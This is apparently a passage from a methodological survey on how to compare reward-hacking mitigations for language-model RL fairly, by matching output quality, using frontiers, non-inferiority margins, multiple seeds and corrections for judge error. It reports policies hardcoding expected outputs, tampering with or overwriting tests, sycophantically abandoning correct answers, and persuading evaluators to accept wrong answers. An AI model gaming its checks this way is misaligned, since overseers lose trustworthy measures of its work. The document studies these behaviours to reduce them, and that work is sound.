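A constraint on training can lower the hacking rate by blocking exploits or by keeping the policy from learning much. The rate alone doesn't show which happened. Comparing hacking rates at equal output quality can separate the two effects, because a policy that has learned little will also score poorly on quality.

### The least trained model often hacks least

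Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, trained Llama-3.1-8B on programming problems where a policy could cheat by hardcoding the expected outputs or tampering with the tests. The cheating rate was 56.9% with ordinary PPO, 18.4% with the team's method, and 3.8% for the reference model, which had no RL. Comparing hacking rates alone would therefore favor skipping RL, even though the reference model solved only 31.6% of held-out problems, compared with 38.4% for the team's method.

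A mitigation can also remove a skill along with the exploit, as the strict instruction against tampering did in the experiment by Khalifa and colleagues.

### Equal KL divergence does not mean equal optimisation

Gao and colleagues warn against comparing policies from different methods at the same KL divergence from the reference model. Divergence is meant to measure how much optimisation each policy has undergone, but the same divergence can reflect very different amounts of optimisation in RL and best-of-$n$ sampling.

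The divergence of best-of-$n$ sampling has a simple formula:

$$D_{\text{KL}} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

Best-of-$n$ stays close to the starting policy because it can only choose among that policy's own responses. Picking the best of 1,000 responses gives a KL divergence of 5.9 nats, and picking the best of 60,000 gives only 10.0. In RL, each step builds on the previous one, and without a KL penalty the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. RL therefore needed far more divergence for the same gain. At equal divergence, an RL policy has effectively been optimised less than a best-of-$n$ policy, so it may hack less only because it is at an earlier stage of optimisation.

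A policy can diverge from the reference model without changing its reward. Suppose the reference model opens half its answers with "Sure" and half with "Of course", and the reward model scores the two equally. A policy that always writes "Sure" adds 0.69 nats of divergence with no change in reward. Picking the best of four responses adds less, 0.64 nats, but could improve quality noticeably. A small, targeted change can also alter behaviour a great deal with little divergence.

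The proxy score is a better common scale for RL and best-of-$n$. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against proxy score, the two methods looked much more alike, although RL started with a larger gap between the scores and later reached a higher gold peak. But the proxy score doesn't work for comparing remedies in general, because some change the reward itself and others, such as Dynalize, improve quality while lowering the proxy score.

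KL divergence is still useful within a single method. With the same reward model, policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their peak gold scores at almost the same divergence.

### A procedure for matching quality

A fair comparison takes six steps:

1. **Fix the exploit, the detector and the prompts.** Changing any of them after seeing results makes it easy to favour one method.
2. **Choose a quality measure that training doesn't use.** It also shouldn't give credit for the exploit. A helpfulness score that rises with flattery would make a sycophantic policy look better than it is.
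3. **Vary the strength of every method.** The settings should run from too weak to too strong. Each run should also save checkpoints, which add points to the comparison without further training.
4. **Draw each method's frontier.** Plot hacking rate against quality for every checkpoint, then drop any point that another point from the same method beats on both.
5. **Read off the hacking rates at equal quality.** Do this at several levels, because frontiers can cross. If one method never reaches the quality of the other, there is nothing to match at that level.
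6. **Repeat the training with new random seeds.**

Baselines need as much tuning as the new method. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* does this fairly well in its preference-training experiments. It tunes the strength of both the KL penalty and gradient regularisation, and varies the learning rate for each.

Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, recommends choosing one primary metric before the experiment and reporting the secondary metrics whether or not they favor the new method. Here the primary metric would be the hacking rate at a stated level of quality, and the secondary metrics would be fluency, variety and retained abilities.

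Frontiers are also biased because they keep only the best points. Suppose every setting of a method is equally good and each measurement has random error with a standard deviation of 2 points. The best of 3 settings looks about 1.7 points better than average, and the best of 30 about 4 points better. A method tested at more settings therefore gets a better frontier by luck. Researchers can remove much of this bias by choosing checkpoints on one set of prompts and reporting results on another.

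### How *ODIN* compared frontiers

*ODIN*, the study that trained a reward model with separate scores for length and quality, is a published example of most of these steps. It measured hacking by average response length and quality by a GPT-4 judge, which compared each policy's answers with the starting model's on 300 open-ended prompts. GPT-4 rated every pair twice, with the order swapped. The summary score was

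$$50 + 100 \times \frac{\text{wins} - \text{losses}}{\text{prompts}}$$

A policy that wins 45% of comparisons and loses 30% scores 65.

The PPO search covered learning rates, KL penalties, two kinds of clipping and the amount of data per update, for 324 possible combinations. The researchers did not finish the runs with the weakest KL penalty. Each run took about 11 hours on eight A100 processors, so the full grid would take about 150 days on one such machine. They evaluated checkpoints from each run at step 500, the last step and the step with the highest reward.

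The policies trained on *ODIN*'s quality score had the higher frontier at every average length from 210 tokens upwards. The starting model averaged 220. The search over baselines was larger and included runs with clipped rewards and length penalties. Luck in picking the best points should therefore have favoured the baselines, which makes the result more convincing.

Eight college students then compared answers from policies with similar average lengths, at about 220, 238 and 265 tokens. They preferred *ODIN*'s answers at all three lengths, and the margin widened as length grew.

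*ODIN* compares quality at matched answer length, which is the exploit it studies. Its plot of score against length can also show how long each method's answers must be to reach a given score. Matching on length largely cancels GPT-4's bias toward longer answers, but it doesn't correct for other biases, such as those toward confident answers or neat formatting. Length is also an imperfect measure of hacking, since some longer answers are better.

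### Partial frontiers in recent work

Few studies yet report complete frontiers for competing training methods. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) plots hacking rate against the rate of winning without hacking across 21 text games. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best on that frontier. But the points represent finished models from different developers, so the plot can't show which training method reduced hacking.

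*Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) varies the strength of its method, which restricts training to a few directions taken from a clean run. Allowing one direction suppressed hacking most but limited what the policy could learn. With five or ten directions, the policy kept more true reward and still hacked later than the baselines. Ordinary RL, gradient regularisation and SAM all had a true reward of zero at the end of the second pass through the data. Only a similar sweep of gradient regularisation's strength would show whether a stronger penalty could have prevented its collapse.

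When two methods both nearly eliminate hacking, another option is to match on hacking and compare correctness. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) uses a limited budget of expensive checks to prevent hacking in GRPO, and tested this method with and without dividing advantages by their standard deviation. Late in training, the version without the division hacked at most 0.12% of the time, and the other version also suppressed hacking. The version without the division led in correctness by 4.5 to 11.1 points, depending on the seed. On held-out problems, it led by only about 2 points in the two seeds reported, and in one of those seeds 18.7% of its responses were unreadable, mostly because they hit the length limit.

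Paech and colleagues compared FTPO and DPO at settings where each reduced writing quality by less than 1%, which comes close to matching on quality.

### A worked example

Adversarial Reward Auditing (ARA), the method developed by Beigi and colleagues, first trains two models against each other. One, the Hacker, learns to get high scores from a fixed reward model without being caught. The other, the Auditor, is a small classifier that reads the reward model's internal features and estimates the probability $A$ that a response is genuine. A new policy then trains on

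$$r_{\text{gated}} = r \times A^{\gamma}$$

where $\gamma$ sets how harsh the gate is. At $\gamma = 2$, a response with $A = 0.9$ keeps 81% of its reward and one with $A = 0.2$ keeps 4%. The formula assumes positive scores, since shrinking a negative score towards zero would reward the exploit.

The sycophancy test measured how often a policy abandoned a correct answer after the user disagreed. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B. Adv-RM retrains the reward model on responses that an ensemble disagrees about, while the "retrained reward model" learned from the Hacker's responses. GPT-4o judged the win rate against the reference model. The last column is calculated as explained below.

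| Method | Sycophancy | Helpfulness | Win rate | Sycophancy of a KL mixture with equal helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 34.1% | 44.8 | – | – |
| PPO | 67.6% | 79.2 | 62.3% | – |
| PPO with KL penalty | 53.8% | 70.1 | 62.8% | – |
| ODIN | 48.4% | 67.2 | 64.1% | 51.5% |
| Ensemble | 49.8% | 66.9 | 64.1% | 51.3% |
| InfoRM | 43.7% | 65.2 | 63.7% | 50.0% |
| Adv-RM | 47.6% | 72.8 | 66.2% | 57.9% |
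| Retrained reward model | 43.1% | 70.4 | 64.8% | 54.3% |
| ARA | 36.4% | 78.6 | 71.8% | 66.7% |

The retrained reward model and the KL penalty led to almost the same helpfulness, 70.4 and 70.1, so their sycophancy rates can be compared without adjustment. The retrained reward model's policy was sycophantic 10.7 percentage points less often than the KL penalty's. The gap was 10.8 points with each of the other two base models, Llama-2-7B and Qwen-2.5-7B, again at nearly equal helpfulness.

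No KL-penalised policy in the table matches Adv-RM's helpfulness of 72.8, but a mixture of two policies can. If a developer sent a random 30% of requests to the PPO policy and the rest to the KL-penalised one, average helpfulness would be 72.8 and sycophancy would be 57.9%, about 10 points above Adv-RM's. The last column repeats this calculation for each method. For methods less helpful than the KL-penalised policy, it mixes that policy with the reference model.

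These mixtures set a lower bound on how well the KL penalty can do, since an intermediate coefficient might do better. Apart from measurement error, each method's advantage over a well-tuned KL penalty is therefore at most what the table implies. Tuning could easily erase the ensemble's 1.5-point advantage, but ARA's 30-point advantage would be much harder to erase.

InfoRM's policy was 3.9 points less sycophantic than Adv-RM's but also 7.6 points less helpful, so the two methods can't be ranked. Either might be less sycophantic if both were adjusted to the same helpfulness. InfoRM ranks below the retrained reward model, which did better on both measures.

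Some comparisons also depend on the quality measure. Adding a KL penalty to PPO lowered the helpfulness score by 9.1 points, but the two policies' win rates were within half a point of each other. InfoRM falls behind the KL penalty on helpfulness but not on win rate. The helpfulness score may partly reward agreeing with the user, which would inflate PPO's result. ARA beats every other mitigation on both measures.

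### What one setting per method leaves unknown

The table has one point for each method, so it can't show the shape of any frontier. InfoRM might have been more helpful with a weaker bottleneck, and the KL penalty might have done better with another coefficient or an earlier checkpoint. A policy's position also depends partly on how much effort went into tuning it, and researchers usually know their own method best.

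Beigi and colleagues varied ARA's settings one at a time. The evasion weight controls how strongly the Hacker tries to avoid the Auditor. Raising it from 0.5 to 1.0 lowered sycophancy from 36.4% to 34.9%, but also lowered helpfulness from 78.6 to 73.9. At 0.1, both measures were worse than at 0.5, with sycophancy at 43.0% and helpfulness at 76.5. These tests covered seven settings of the Hacker and Auditor's training, and every variant did better on both measures than the retrained reward model. In separate tests, two extreme values of one setting in the Auditor's loss gave sycophancy of 43.4% and 43.6%, slightly worse than the retrained reward model's 43.1%. ARA's lead therefore holds under moderate changes to its own settings, though it could still depend on weak settings for the other methods.

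### When is quality equal?

A test that finds no significant difference between two methods doesn't show that they have equal quality, though researchers often conclude that it does. As Krishnamachari explains, a small or noisy experiment can miss a large difference. If one policy gives good answers to 60 of 100 prompts and another to 50 of a different 100, the difference isn't significant at the usual 5% level, but the 95% confidence interval for the true gap runs from about −4 to 24 points.

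A non-inferiority test asks whether the new method could be worse by an amount that matters. Researchers first choose a margin $\varepsilon$, the largest loss of quality they would accept. They then estimate the loss with a 95% confidence interval, and the method passes if the interval's upper end is below $\varepsilon$. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), an audit of models that output decisions, uses a margin of 2 points for accuracy. With that margin, significance and non-inferiority can give different answers:

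| Estimated loss | 95% interval | Significant difference? | Non-inferior? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | −3.0 to 5.0 | No | No |
| 0.5 | −0.5 to 1.5 | No | Yes |
| 1.0 | 0.5 to 1.5 | Yes | Yes |

*Confidence Is Not a Promise* counts a method as more efficient if its results are non-inferior and it clearly uses less of some resource. The same test suits reward hacking, where a method passes if its quality is non-inferior and the whole interval for the change in hacking rate lies below zero.

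Researchers have to set the margin before they see the results, because otherwise they can choose one that fits them. Few seem to do so. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) examined 16 sources that claimed a compressed model was equivalent to the original. None had declared a numerical margin in advance, and 10 attached no number to the claim.

In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), making the test environments harder to exploit cut exploits by tool-using agents from 6.5% to 0.8%. Task success was 83.2% before and 82.8% after, which the paper calls "statistically indistinguishable". The published interval for the drop in exploits suggests about 3,300 attempts per condition. If those attempts were independent, task success could have fallen by as much as 2.2 points, so quality would count as matched under a 3-point margin but narrowly fail a 2-point one.

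The same check applies to GAA's sentiment result, a difference of −0.002 ± 0.025 from ordinary PPO. If ±0.025 is a 95% interval, GAA's sentiment could be up to 0.027 lower, which is within a margin of 0.05 but not one of 0.02. If it is a standard error, GAA's sentiment could be slightly more than 0.05 lower, which exceeds both margins.

Passing is informative only if the margin is much smaller than the gain from training, because otherwise the reference model would pass too. In ARA's sycophancy experiment, PPO raised helpfulness by 34.4 points, so a 2-point margin would exclude a policy that had barely trained. If GAA's short runs hardly improved sentiment, a margin of 0.05 might not exclude any policy.

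### How much training runs differ

Two runs with identical settings can produce different policies because the random seed changes details such as the order of the data. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated one recipe with different seeds and found that the variation between runs was roughly twice the sampling error that researchers usually report.

If repeated runs of one method have quality scores with a standard deviation of 2 points, two single runs could differ by up to about 5.5 points by chance. With ten runs of each method, chance differences between the averages would mostly stay below 2 points.

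Hacking rates can vary much more between runs, because a policy may discover an exploit or miss it. *Steering RL Training* compared ways to stop a small model from overwriting the tests for its programs, with three runs per condition. Most runs ended with almost no hacking or with rates of 40% to 60%. With one penalty, which used a detector that was right 90% of the time, only one of the three runs hacked, so the average hacking rate of 15% doesn't describe any of them well.

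None of the three runs hacked when the penalty used a probe that was right only 80% of the time. This doesn't show that the probe was better, because if each run had a one-in-three chance of hacking, all three would still avoid it about 30% of the time. Ruling out a risk that high at the usual 5% level takes eight runs without hacking.

More prompts can't replace more training runs, because even ten thousand responses from one trained policy are evidence from only one run. Krishnamachari uses the term pseudoreplication for counting such related observations as if they were independent. He suggests 10 seeds as a practical minimum and 30 as comfortable. *Steering RL Training* averaged its three runs for each problem and then tested for differences across problems, so adding problems would make its results look more certain without any new training. GAA's experiment is unusually strong in this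 respect, with 50 policies per method.

Large runs cost too much to repeat 30 times. Beigi and colleagues used three seeds but don't report how much the results varied between them. The gaps were similar across three base models, which is some evidence that the retrained reward model's advantage is real.

### Errors in the detector and the judge

Detectors and judges make mistakes, and these change the measured rates even with unlimited data. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a correction for yes-or-no judgements. Suppose a detector catches a share $q_1$ of hacks and correctly clears a share $q_0$ of honest responses. If it flags a share $\hat p$ of all responses, the estimated true hacking rate is

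$$\hat\theta = \frac{\hat p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

With $q_1 = 0.9$ and $q_0 = 0.7$, a policy that hacks 10% of the time appears to hack 36% of the time, and one that hacks 40% of the time appears to hack 54% of the time. The real gap of 30 percentage points appears to be only 18. The same formula applies to a judge that marks answers as good or bad.

Researchers have to estimate $q_0$ and $q_1$ from human-labelled responses. For a judge with these error rates, Lee and colleagues found that about 200 labels can give an interval 10 points wide, even with unlimited test responses. Narrowing it to 4 points, or ±2, would take roughly 1,250 labels, so testing small quality margins with a mediocre judge requires many more labels.

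If the judge makes the same errors on both policies, the measured gap shrinks but keeps its direction. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that the direction can reverse when the errors differ. On a set of mathematics questions, one judge's raw verdicts put two models 4.6 points apart, when their true accuracy differed by only 0.3 points in the opposite direction. On biology questions, a correction that assumed equal errors for both models indicated with high confidence that the less accurate one was better. Fiedler recommends checking the judge's accuracy on each model separately.

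Preference training can teach a policy to persuade, so evaluators are likely to misjudge some policies more often than others. Suppose two policies are each right half the time, and evaluators accept 90% of the right answers from both. Wen and colleagues' evaluators accepted 47% of wrong answers before training and 70% after. If those rates applied to the two policies, they would appear to be right 68.5% and 80% of the time. Matching policies on apparent quality would then pair the persuasive policy with one that is actually better.

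Errors in measured quality also change the hacking rate at matched quality. In ARA's results, sycophancy rose by about 0.8 points for each extra point of helpfulness between the reference model and the KL-penalised policy, and by 1.5 points between that policy and ordinary PPO. A 2-point error in helpfulness would therefore shift the matched sycophancy rate by 1.6 to 3 points, which is enough to erase the ensemble's advantage but not those of Adv-RM, the retrained reward model or ARA.
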